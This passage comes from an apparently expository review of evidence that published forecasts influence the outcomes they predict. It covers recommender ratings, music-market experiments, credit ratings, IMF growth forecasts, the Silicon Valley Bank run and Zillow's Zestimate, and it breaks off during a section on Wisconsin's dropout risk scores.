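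Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed the role of memory by asking people to rate something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it out of five stars. Some were shown an invented prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Those who saw the prediction before the episode gave an average of 2.78 stars if it was low and 3.48 if it was high. People who saw no prediction averaged 3.22.

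The gap was about the same when people saw the prediction after the episode, too late to affect how much they enjoyed it. The prediction therefore probably affected how they turned their opinion into a rating. A forecast of someone's rating can be self-fulfilling even if it doesn't affect their enjoyment, much as a crime forecast can increase recorded crime without increasing crime.

Trust also seemed to matter. When the researchers said the system was at an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This result suggests that a warning label could weaken a forecast's influence, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people.

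The second experiment used a working recommender system and 197 new participants. The researchers showed some people the system's real prediction, showed others a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and showed the rest no prediction. After adjusting for the real predictions, ratings in the raised group were 0.52 stars higher than in the lowered group. Ratings did not differ detectably between people who saw the real prediction and people who saw none, so switching the predictions off would not have revealed this influence.

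In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and the relationship was nearly linear. This directly measures the slope of a response curve, with a rating in place of a probability. Dividing the difference in ratings between the high and low groups by the three stars between their predictions gives lower slopes for the first two experiments, about 0.23 and 0.17.

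This shift toward the recommender's predictions makes its errors look smaller, as happens with any self-fulfilling forecast. The recommender then uses the biased ratings to predict what other people will like, which worried Cosley and colleagues.

Laboratory participants have little reason to resist the influence of a number on a screen, since nothing depends on their rating. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. The researchers randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't watched. Recommendations increased viewing by more than users noticing the films could explain. Information about whether a film is worth watching therefore seems to influence what people watch outside the laboratory too.

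### Songs with a head start

A small influence on each person can become a large influence on the outcome if later people react to what earlier ones did. Nobody can rerun an election to check for this, but *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) ran several copies of a music market called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants could listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what anyone else had done, while others saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

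The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds", each with its own counts. Every world had the same songs and similar listeners, so if a song was a hit in one and a flop in another, the difference came from chance events that later listeners amplified. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible".

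A download count records past choices, but it works like a forecast when listeners take it as a sign of what they will enjoy, and researchers can falsify it as they can a forecast. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 new participants, the false popularity of most songs was self-fulfilling and became real over time, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. Quality evidently limits how much false popularity can help a song, as the first experiment also suggested.

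Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. People were more likely to listen to a popular song, but its popularity did not affect whether they downloaded it after hearing it. In the altered-rating experiments, by contrast, the number shown did affect people's judgement of something they had just seen. This may be because a predicted rating suggests an answer to the exact question people are about to answer, while a download count mainly suggests which songs to try.

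*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly gave some comments an artificial first vote, either positive or negative. Comments that started with a positive vote were more likely to receive further positive votes than comments left alone. Those that started with a negative vote attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones, apparently because readers wanted to correct a low score, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People can thus correct an error in one direction while letting the opposite error persist, so researchers should test forecasts that are too high separately from those that are too low.

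### Feedback loops in simulations and in the field

Recommender systems learn from clicks they helped to produce. For example, a search engine might rank two web pages, A and B, by their clicks. In the top position, A would get 40 clicks per 100 searches and B, which users like better, would get 60. Either page would get half as many in second place. If A happens to start at the top, it gets 40 clicks and B gets 30, so the search engine will always keep A there, and its data will appear to confirm the choice. B would overtake A only if it were more than twice as appealing.

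If a randomised experiment has found that second place halves a page's clicks, the engine can correct for this by doubling B's 30 clicks, which shows that B should rank first. Occasionally swapping the pages' positions at random would also reveal this.

In the Powermeter data, whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average, even when it was normally third. Raw clicks, if treated as a measure of quality, would therefore have supported any of the orders tested. But Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when Powermeter moved it there, which is evidence that Google's ranking also predicted what users would prefer. Both the quality of the result and its position contributed to the 43 per cent.

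If a recommender kept adopting users' ratings as its next predictions, a slope of 0.35 would make an initial error fade within a few rounds, consistent with Kehrenberg and colleagues' 2026 analysis of repeated retraining. A ranking, however, can preserve an error because a tiny difference in scores can decide the top position.

Simulations can follow such loops for thousands of rounds, but their results depend on how the researchers assume people behave. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar found that a recommender's effect on the spread of sales depended mainly on how it changed the prominence of different products. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) points to another assumption, about when people follow a crowd. Following a crowd can be sensible when the crowd knows more, so a visitor to an unfamiliar city might pick a busy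 restaurant. But if an app sent most of the diners there, the crowd is weaker evidence about the food. A simulation in which users notice this will produce a weaker loop than one in which they copy any crowd.

Field experiments measure real responses but rarely let them accumulate. Powermeter ran for five months, but each search was a separate trial and Google didn't rebuild its ranking around the rearranged results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains that browser extensions can change what individuals see but are unsuitable for experiments that must change a whole group's experience together. Experiments that use them therefore miss how people react to one another. Music Lab captured these reactions, but in a small market that the researchers invented. There is good evidence that the individual links in a feedback loop exist, but much weaker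 evidence about how much the whole loop changes a large platform over several years.

### From clicks to events outside the platform

The Powermeter study began with the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the results and displayed its own in shopping boxes. To estimate the harm to a rival, an investigator needs to know how far Google can redirect clicks and how much of the rival's traffic depends on those clicks.

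Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which a rival site gets 80 per cent of its referrals from Google, and 70 per cent of those come while the site is among the top two results. They reduce the 66 per cent loss for the top result by a fifth, to about 53 per cent, to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Multiplying the three figures gives about 30 per cent, the share of the site's traffic that Google could redirect. The uncertainty in the 66 per cent figure carries over to this estimate, which is of lost visits rather than lost sales. The loss of sales could be smaller if the people who stop visiting were the least likely to buy, or larger if they were the most likely to.

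Clicks are an even poorer guide to opinions, which researchers can measure directly. Piccardi and colleagues describe an experiment on 1,256 users of X in the ten days before the 2024 American presidential election. A language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and a browser extension moved the high-scoring posts up or down each person's feed. People who saw fewer of these posts reported less hostility towards political opponents and, for a time, less anger and sadness, while those who saw more reported more hostility and more negative emotions. A ranking can therefore affect how people feel about politics, but Piccardi and colleagues don't report whether anyone voted differently.

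The altered-rating experiments are more informative about AI forecasts than the click experiments, because a chatbot that gives an 80 per cent chance of a recession is also giving people a number to believe. But each participant fully controlled the outcome, which was their own rating. No reader controls whether there is a recession, so the slope of 0.35 can't be applied to recession forecasts.

Powermeter's method would apply to AI forecasts better than its numerical results would. Piccardi and colleagues note that browser extensions can edit the text of a page as well as the order of its contents. With participants' consent, researchers could use an extension to hide an AI's probability from randomly chosen readers and record what they do next, such as placing a trade or moving their savings.

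## Credit ratings, growth forecasts and bank runs

Recessions, defaults and bank runs depend on lenders, governments and depositors, who often see the same forecast and watch one another's reactions. A forecast of these events might therefore do more harm or good than a predicted film rating, but researchers can rarely randomize it.

Without randomisation, the main obstacle to measuring a forecast's influence is that the forecast and the outcome can have the same cause. For example, a firm's loss of its biggest customer can lead to both a downgrade and, months later, a default. Economists therefore look for cases where the forecast changed for some reason other than news about the borrower, the country or the bank.

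### How a rating can cause a default

A credit rating is a forecast in the form of a grade. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, grades borrowers from Aaa, for those least likely to default, down to C. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) lists several ways in which a low grade costs a borrower money. Regulations stop some banks and pension funds from buying low-rated bonds, and require banks and insurers to hold more capital against them. A downgrade can also trigger a clause in a loan contract that raises the interest rate. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 survey by Moody's in which 87.5 per cent of firms reported having such clauses.

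Higher interest makes default more likely, which would justify a lower rating. Rating agencies have found this circularity awkward. A few days after the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 with several clauses tied to its credit rating, the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) explained why it didn't usually take such clauses into account: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." In 2004 it accepted that ratings could reflect the clauses, but said questions about circularity remained.

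Because of this loop, more than one rating can be accurate. For example, an agency might give an A to firms with less than a 5 per cent chance of default and a B to the rest. If a certain firm would pay 5 per cent interest and have a 3 per cent chance of default with an A, but pay 9 per cent interest and have an 8 per cent chance of default with a B, either rating would be accurate.

Manso's model shows when this happens. A firm's income rises and falls at random, and its owners stop paying its debts once income drops below a level they choose. The agency wants only to be accurate, and decides how much income a firm needs for each grade. If it demands more income for a good grade, the firm spends more time paying the higher interest rate, so its owners default sooner. An accurate agency then has to be stricter. Each side's reaction reinforces the other's, so there can be several fixed points.

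In one of Manso's numerical examples, a firm's income tends to return to a long-run average and bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's value. Three different sets of ratings are each accurate in this case. The present value of bankruptcy losses is close to zero under the most lenient set and about 10 per cent of the firm's value under the strictest. If income instead drifts up or down with no average to return to, only one set is accurate. So even when ratings affect defaults, an agency may have only one accurate set to publish.

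When there are several fixed points, a small shock can have a large effect. A slight rise in interest rates might eliminate the lenient fixed point, and even a perfectly accurate agency would then have to downgrade the firm by several grades at once. Analysts call this a "credit cliff". Someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that the agency had not been monitoring the firm.

Competition between agencies can also determine which ratings persist. Suppose a loan's interest rate depends on the lower of two agencies' ratings. If both agencies are lenient, one can switch to the strict ratings, which pushes the firm closer to default and makes its rival's ratings wrong, so only the strictest ratings persist. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, only the most lenient persist. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an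 average. The same reasoning would apply to lenders who consulted several AI forecasters and based their interest rates on the most pessimistic forecast.

These results come from a theoretical model with parameters that Manso chose. To measure the loop's strength, researchers need cases where ratings changed while the borrowers stayed the same.

### The finer scale of 1982

In April 1982 Moody's split its broad grades into narrower ones, replacing A, for example, with A1, A2 and A3. It regraded all bonds at once and without warning, and the change was not prompted by anything that had happened to the firms. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) compared the new grades with what investors had expected. When a grade was better than expected, the firm's bonds gained value and its shares lost value, while the firm's total value did not change.

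Share prices can fall on news that a firm is safer, because shareholders keep the profits if a risky firm does well and leave lenders with much of the loss if it does badly. Such news therefore transfers value from shareholders to lenders. Option prices also implied that investors now expected the shares to swing less, so investors evidently believed the new grades. But if they had thought that a worse grade would make bankruptcy much more likely, the total value of the firm should have fallen, because bankruptcy is expensive. It did not, which is some evidence against a strong loop, at least for a change of less than one full grade.

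Tang's *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (2009) followed the same firms for longer. Those that moved up within their old grade went on to borrow more cheaply, issue more debt and invest more than those that moved down. These later differences are harder to interpret than the immediate price changes, because Moody's presumably gave an A1 to firms it thought better than the A3s, and better firms might have invested more anyway. Tang also found that bond prices before the change partly predicted which way a firm would move, so investors already had some of the information in the new grades.

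### The new municipal scale of 2010

A second change of scale came closer to changing only the ratings. Moody's used to grade American cities, counties and school districts on a separate scale, which measured how likely they were to need a rescue from a higher level of government. Over four weeks in April and May 2010, it moved them to the scale it used for companies and countries. According to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, this raised the ratings of more than 18,000 local bodies without any change in their credit risk.

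Some local governments kept their ratings because these already fitted the new scale. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, used these governments as a comparison group. On average, the upgraded governments' ratings rose by half a notch more than the comparison group's, where a notch is one step on the scale. The interest rate on their new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more, in a market where the average was 2.8 per cent. The value of their new bonds rose by about 22 per cent more from the three years before the change to the three years after.

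S&P had not changed its scale, so its ratings served as a placebo test. If the upgraded places had been getting safer, S&P would probably have raised their ratings too, but the two groups' S&P ratings did not diverge.

The upgrades also affected jobs. In the 2017 version of the study, Adelino and colleagues found that upgraded local governments spent more because they could borrow more. They estimate that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each added job cost $20,000 a year in spending. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2018), in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, found that incumbents won larger shares of the vote where Moody's had raised the rating.

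However, a rating is a forecast about default, and these effects don't show whether the upgrades were self-fulfilling. Cheaper borrowing and higher local income make debts easier to repay, but taking on more debt makes repayment harder.

Economists also disagree about why investors reacted. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing*, conclude that ratings still matter to investors and issuers, apart from regulation. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* objects that Moody's had discussed the change since 2002 and that, for most bonds, it followed a formula Moody's had already published. Investors who reacted on the day could have worked out the grades themselves. The objection weakens the claim that investors learned something about risk, but it strengthens the evidence for influence, because the published grades moved prices despite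 containing little news.

Updates to an AI forecaster could provide a similar natural experiment. If a new version raises the forecast chance of default for some firms and leaves it unchanged for others, a researcher can compare what happens to the two groups, using a rival forecaster that did not change as the placebo. But the new version may also draw on more recent facts, so the researcher would need to run both versions on the same information and use only the difference between their forecasts.

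### Firms downgraded because of their country

Rating agencies seldom give a company a higher rating than the government of its country. When an agency downgrades the government, companies at this "sovereign ceiling" are usually downgraded too, while companies rated just below it often keep their ratings. Almeida and colleagues therefore compared 73 companies at or above the ceiling with similar companies below it, in the same country and year.

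In the year of the downgrade, the companies at the ceiling cut investment from 26.6 to 17.7 per cent of capital, a fall of 8.9 percentage points. Investment by the comparison companies fell by 2.6 points. The difference between the two falls is about 6.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, and correcting for imperfect matches between companies raises the estimated difference to 8.9 points. In a digest of the study, Gillum (2017) reports that interest rates on the bonds of companies at the ceiling rose by 0.34 percentage points more than those of the comparison companies within three months of the downgrade, and by 0.61 points more within six.

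A government downgrade usually comes during a crisis, which hurts companies whatever their ratings, but two facts help to rule out the crisis as the explanation for the difference between the two groups. The companies at the ceiling were the stronger ones, so a crisis alone should not have hurt them more. When a government got into financial trouble but kept its rating, the two groups did not differ noticeably in investment, borrowing or interest rates. The size of the effect may still be specific to crises, because a company that loses access to loans then has few other ways to raise money.

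Almeida and colleagues also found larger effects when the downgrade had more effect on how much capital banks had to hold, although they warn that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. If they are right, banking rules caused part of the damage. No such rules are tied to an AI's forecasts, so a modern rating probably has a larger effect than an equally well-known AI forecast would.

### A rating with no rules behind it

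The first bond ratings are a closer comparison. In April 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the railway bonds on the New York Stock Exchange. No law or contract mentioned his grades, and investors had not expected them. He based them mainly on public accounts, many of which he had already printed in his own manuals. An AI forecaster that reads public documents and gives a probability is in much the same position.

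Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, compared bonds that received a worse grade than their prices had implied with bonds of the same grade whose prices already reflected it. After publication, the yield (the annual return that buyers demand) on the bonds with unexpectedly low grades rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. The average yield was a little under 5 per cent.

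The result held when Bernstein and colleagues compared bonds that had started with similar yields, which makes it less likely that unusually expensive bonds would have become cheaper even without the book. It also held when they compared different bonds of the same railway. The two groups' yields had moved together before April. Yields hardly rose for railways with leading bankers on their boards, perhaps because investors already trusted them.

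Within months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same grade and advising readers to buy the cheap ones. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a simple letter grade helped investors who would not have worked through the accounts. This is probably the best evidence from the bond market that a forecast made from public information can move prices without official backing, though the effect is modest and limited to prices.

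### Optimists at the International Monetary Fund

Growth forecasts allow a more direct test, because economists can observe the event itself. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, publishes forecasts for all its member countries twice a year. In one survey, 75 per cent of national authorities agreed that these forecasts were valuable for making their country's economic policy.

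The IMF's record doesn't show whether its forecasts influenced the economies they covered. If a recession arrives unexpectedly, the earlier forecast was too optimistic by definition, even if nobody read it. Of the 456 recessions the IMF predicted a year ahead between 1990 and 2016, 198 never happened. Some of those 198 forecasts may have been wrong from the start, and others may have prompted governments to act in time.

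In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) separated optimism from bad luck by looking at who made the forecasts. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for each country and has a large say in the forecast. Mission chiefs change countries every few years, and some are consistently more optimistic than others. When an optimistic chief replaces a pessimistic one, the forecast tends to rise even if the country's prospects have not changed.

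They compiled a list of 705 mission chiefs, of whom 475 had worked on more than one country. To measure the optimism of Rwanda's mission chief, for example, they used only that person's forecast errors for other countries, such as Albania and Thailand, so that a recession in Rwanda could not make the chief look like an optimist. Chiefs who had been one percentage point too optimistic elsewhere overestimated growth in a new country by about 0.1 points, a small but detectable effect.

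Using this signal alone, Beaudry and Willems estimate that overestimating annual growth by one percentage point raises the chance of a recession three years later by 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 28. They define a recession as any year in which income per person falls, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Their preferred estimate is 8 percentage points, and it also uses the team's error in its first-year forecast as a sign of how optimistic the team was.

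The second signal is less convincing than the first. A country that was already slowing down would produce a forecast error in the first year and might have a recession later, whatever the IMF had said. Beaudry and Willems reply that most recessions start suddenly. They also tested whether the two signals led to compatible results. The test rejected compatibility at the usual 5 per cent level in the simplest analysis of all countries, but not once the analysis accounted for debt, inflation and trade. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the figure of 8 points.

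A more basic worry is that mission chiefs also advise governments. An optimistic one might advise a government to spend freely, and that advice, rather than the forecast, could cause the later recession. Beaudry and Willems found no effect in advanced economies, which have plenty of other forecasts to read, and they take this as a sign that the forecast matters rather than the advice. But rich countries may also pay less attention to the IMF's advice, so this check can't fully separate the effect of the forecast from that of the advice.

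The effect seems to work through debt. After a more optimistic forecast, growth is faster for about two years and slower from the fourth year onwards. Private borrowing rises quickly, government borrowing rises from the second year, and investment falls as a share of the economy. This part of the analysis uses all forecasts, including well-founded ones, so the faster early growth may be what the IMF foresaw. Foresight doesn't explain the later slowdown well, because a good forecaster would not predict high growth just before a fall.

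If the whole pattern is real, the same forecast is self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later, so a researcher who stopped measuring after one year would get the direction of the later effect wrong.

The American Economic Association's *The downside of great expectations* (2022) reports that, in the final version of the study, overestimating growth by one point reduced growth three years later by about one point. In follow-up work by Willems and Ramzy Al-Amine, described in the same article, excessive caution had a much smaller benefit. An overly optimistic growth forecast therefore probably affects growth more than an equally overcautious one.

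This method depends on different people forecasting for different countries. If every finance ministry used the same AI model, an optimistic bias in its forecasts would affect them all at once, leaving no differences to compare. Several models with different biases, adopted by different ministries for reasons such as price or language, would more closely resemble the IMF's rotating chiefs.

### Why depositors run

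A forecast could do damage fastest at a bank. The standard explanation of bank runs comes from a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money. Each dollar invested becomes $1.50 if the bank holds the investment to the end, but only $1 if it has to sell early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait. If only the 25 people who need their money withdraw early, the other 75 get $1.45 each. But if all 100 ask for $1.10, the bank runs out of money after paying 90 of them in full. A depositor who doesn't need the money early therefore does best by doing what most of the others do.

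In this example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once 73 people withdraw. The bank has the same assets in both outcomes, so the difference comes entirely from what depositors expect each other to do. Manso notes that Diamond and Dybvig allowed for outcomes that depend on a random event unrelated to the bank, which economists call a *sunspot*. A published forecast could be a sunspot even if everyone knew it was worthless, as long as each depositor expected the others to act on it. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because insured depositors get their money back whatever the others do.

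Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, in *Credit ratings and investments*, found this kind of reasoning in laboratory markets. Ratings strongly affected where people invested. When investment affected how well firms did, ratings worked mainly by changing people's beliefs about other investors rather than about the firms. Inflated ratings tended to improve results because they encouraged people to invest together. Optimism did harm in the IMF's data, perhaps because the laboratory participants, unlike countries, did not build up debts that came due years later.

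### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) calls this the largest bank run in history. Local start-ups held a large share of the deposits, and well-known figures among them had been voicing alarm on Twitter.

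In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) compared banks across the United States, because one bank's failure can't show what Twitter contributed. They measured each bank's exposure to Twitter before the run began, so the run couldn't inflate the measure. During the run, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. Banks with more exposure also had larger withdrawals that quarter, especially if they were already vulnerable to a run.

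The size of the effect depends on the analysis. In June 2023, Cookson and colleagues had put the extra loss at 6.6 points for the third of banks with the most exposure. People who discuss banks on Twitter may know one another, hold large uninsured deposits and hear rumours early, so they might have run just as quickly by telephone. No measure of exposure can remove this weakness in the comparison. Cookson and colleagues report that other characteristics of the banks and the market do not explain the result, but they could not assign Twitter users to banks at random.

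In their hourly data, a bank's share price tended to fall when the bank had received a lot of attention on Twitter over the previous four hours, particularly if it was already at risk. The fall depended on how much people talked about the bank and how widely they shared the messages, and negative wording did not make it worse.

If this is right, the number in a forecast may matter less than the fact that someone published it, as in the earlier example of a small bank that few people had wondered about. Researchers would need a group that saw no forecast to detect the effect of publication itself. The tweets came from people, and most were not forecasts, so the size of their effect is weak evidence of how much a chatbot's warning would matter.

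### From prices to defaults

The table sorts the main results by how far along the loop they reach. A dash means a study's main results do not include that step.

| Study | Price | Behaviour | The event itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Yields 0.14 to 0.26 points higher after a bad surprise | – | – |
| Kliger and Sarig | Bonds up and shares down after a good surprise | – | – |
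| Tang | Cheaper borrowing after an upgrade | More debt and investment | – |
| Adelino and colleagues | Yields about 0.4 points lower after an upgrade | 22% more in new bonds, and more jobs | – |
| Almeida and colleagues | Yields 0.61 points higher within six months of a downgrade | Investment 6.4 to 8.9 points lower | – |
| Beaudry and Willems | – | More public and private debt | Recession about 8 points likelier after over-optimism |
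| Cookson and colleagues | Shares 4.3 points lower at exposed banks | Larger withdrawals | – |

Only the IMF study measures an effect on the event that was forecast. For credit ratings, an effect on default has to be inferred from higher borrowing costs. A company with $1 billion of debt might have to renew a fifth of it in a given year. An extra 0.61 percentage points would add about $1.2 million a year to its interest bill. A healthy company would hardly notice, but one already struggling to pay might fail. If the struggling company cut investment, it would save cash now but might have less income later, so even the direction of the effect on default is uncertain.

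For banks, the evidence does not establish the step from withdrawals to failure. Larger withdrawals are part of a run, but most of the banks with heavy withdrawals survived the quarter, and a central bank or a buyer can rescue a bank that would otherwise fail.

Defaults are also rare, so measuring the missing step takes many cases. By the earlier calculation for a randomised experiment, detecting a rise in the default rate from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,830 cases in each group. Almeida and colleagues had only 73 companies at the ceiling. A lender whose AI scores tens of thousands of small firms would have enough cases, as long as something other than the firms' own prospects had changed some of the scores.

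## Home valuations and risk scores produced by algorithms

An update to an algorithm can change thousands of forecasts overnight without any change in the people or things being forecast. Zillow, an American property website, has made several such updates to its *Zestimate*, an estimate of what a home would sell for. The company publishes Zestimates for more than 110 million homes, most of them not for sale. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network calculates the estimate from tax records, past sales, the home's features and local market conditions. Zillow states on the same page that the Zestimate "does not set or influence a home's list price".

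Zestimates are often close to sale prices. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, the estate agent Dan Firks quotes Zillow's median errors for August 2026 as 1.78 per cent for homes on the market and 7.20 per cent for other homes. A likely reason for the gap is that the algorithm uses the asking price as an input once a home is listed. In Boston in 2019 and 2020, the average Zestimate of homes that came up for sale rose from about $782,000 before listing to $827,000 just afterwards, close to the average asking price of $831,000.

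A match between the Zestimate and the sale price is not evidence that the Zestimate influenced the price. The buyer may have based the offer on the Zestimate, but the Zestimate may also have been set to match an asking price that the buyer then agreed to pay. Even without an asking price, the two numbers would tend to agree because both depend on the home's size and location.

### Three updates in 2019

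Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used updates to the algorithm to separate these explanations. Every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, they collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. This gave them the Zestimates that visitors had seen. The history chart on a home's page is a poor substitute, because Zillow sometimes recalculates it with a newer version of the algorithm.

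Zillow changed its Zestimate algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Suppose an update gave more weight to bathrooms, so that Zestimates rose for homes with several bathrooms and fell for homes with one. If owners of homes with several bathrooms began asking higher prices at the same time, the new Zestimates would probably be the reason. Fu and colleagues used only the part of each Zestimate that they could predict from the updates and the home's recorded features. The method assumes that people didn't happen to change how they valued features such as bathrooms on the same dates.

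A Zestimate 1 per cent higher before listing raised the asking price by an estimated 0.73 per cent. On a $300,000 home, an extra $3,000 on the Zestimate would add about $2,200 to the asking price. The estimate falls to 0.58 per cent for homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest. Both figures contradict Zillow's statement about list prices.

The effect on buyers was smaller. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent. This result comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, since Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose prices. It also depends on the June update, without which the estimate drops to 0.05 with a standard error of 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The main analysis showed no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long it took to sell.

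The figure of 0.08 also leaves out any influence the Zestimate has on buyers through the asking price. An owner who asks for $2,200 more because of the Zestimate may get some of that money, so the total effect on sale prices could be larger.

Two other studies found that sale prices respond to the Zestimate. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, and found that prices followed changes in the Zestimate that originated outside the local market. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used updates to the algorithm, and estimated that an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate adds about $1,500 to the sale price. Fu and colleagues caution that earlier research on the Zestimate relied largely on the history chart, which may not show what buyers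 saw. The finding that a higher Zestimate raises sale prices is well supported, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

A Zestimate predicts a home's sale price, so Malik and Manzoor's figure means that the response curve has a slope of 0.15.

### Whether errors fade or grow

Zillow's algorithm learns from sale prices that it has helped to set, so an error in one home's valuation could spread to others. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes tended to rise by $2,000 or more.

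Fu and colleagues simulated this loop for 10,000 similar homes, using the responses they had estimated from the real market. They raised the Zestimates by an average of 20 per cent and let the simulated owners and buyers react. Asking prices jumped and sale prices rose slightly, but both returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks.

The error fades because asking prices change by less than the Zestimates that influence them. If Zestimates are 20 per cent too high, asking prices rise by 0.733 × 20, or about 14.7 per cent. Even if each new Zestimate fully reflected the latest asking prices, the next asking prices would be only 10.7 per cent too high, and the ones after that 7.9 per cent. Sale prices, which also feed into the Zestimate, moved less than asking prices, which made the error fade faster.

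In the simulation, a higher asking price affects the sale price only by raising the Zestimate, but buyers may also pay more simply because the owner asked for more. In the real data, a home with a 1 per cent higher asking price sold for about 0.94 per cent more, partly because better homes have higher asking prices. If the asking price's influence explained that whole difference, a Zestimate that was 1 per cent too high would raise the sale price by about 0.8 per cent. Errors would then last longer than in the simulation but would still fade.

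Fu and colleagues used the pandemic as a rough check. They identified postcodes where homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for unexpectedly high or low prices compared with their asking prices. If the loop preserved such shocks, the gap in asking prices between the two groups should have lasted. Asking prices were 4 to 5 per cent higher in the postcodes with unexpectedly high sale prices between May and August, but only 2 to 3 per cent higher by the end of the year, a gap that chance could explain. This fits the simulation, but there was no similar market without Zestimates for comparison.

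Malik and Manzoor agree that an error on a single home fades. They also expect no price bubbles, because errors on different homes are unrelated. What grows in their model is the weight that people put on the Zestimate:

valuation = (1 − α) × own estimate + α × Zestimate

Here α measures how much people rely on the Zestimate, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose Zestimates are typically $20,000 away from what homes would have fetched without them. When α is 0.15, sale prices move 15 per cent of the way towards the Zestimates, leaving a gap of $17,000. When α is 0.5, the gap is $10,000. So the algorithm looks more accurate as people rely on it more, which encourages them to rely on it still more. This continues until α reaches 1, when every home sells for its Zestimate and prices no longer reflect what buyers would otherwise have wanted.

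The two sides disagree about whether reliance stays constant. Fu and colleagues hold it fixed at the level they measured in 2019. Malik and Manzoor assume that sellers take the algorithm's reported accuracy at face value and that Zillow does not correct that figure for the Zestimate's effect on prices. They say the problem would be milder, but still present, if everyone understood the feedback loop.

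There is some evidence for each assumption. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance varied with the width of the price range that Zillow displays around each Zestimate. They note that the average range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 per cent after an update in June 2021, although the average error had fallen from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor accept that this doesn't confirm their explanation. In support of the other assumption, Fu and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their study that users adjust their confidence after seeing how homes actually sell. They also found that Zillow was more likely to hide a Zestimate that was far from the asking price.

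Runaway reliance is still only a theoretical possibility, whereas the responses below one come from data. Repeating the measurement at each major update would test for runaway reliance directly, since Malik and Manzoor's model predicts that the slope will rise over the years.

### A risk cut-off in Wisconsin

Schools use risk scores to decide which pupils to help, so a successful warning should make the outcome it predicts less likely. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to predict the chance of graduating on time, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high.

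Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that about 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. This shows that the system could identify pupils in difficulty, but not whether the label helped or harmed them.

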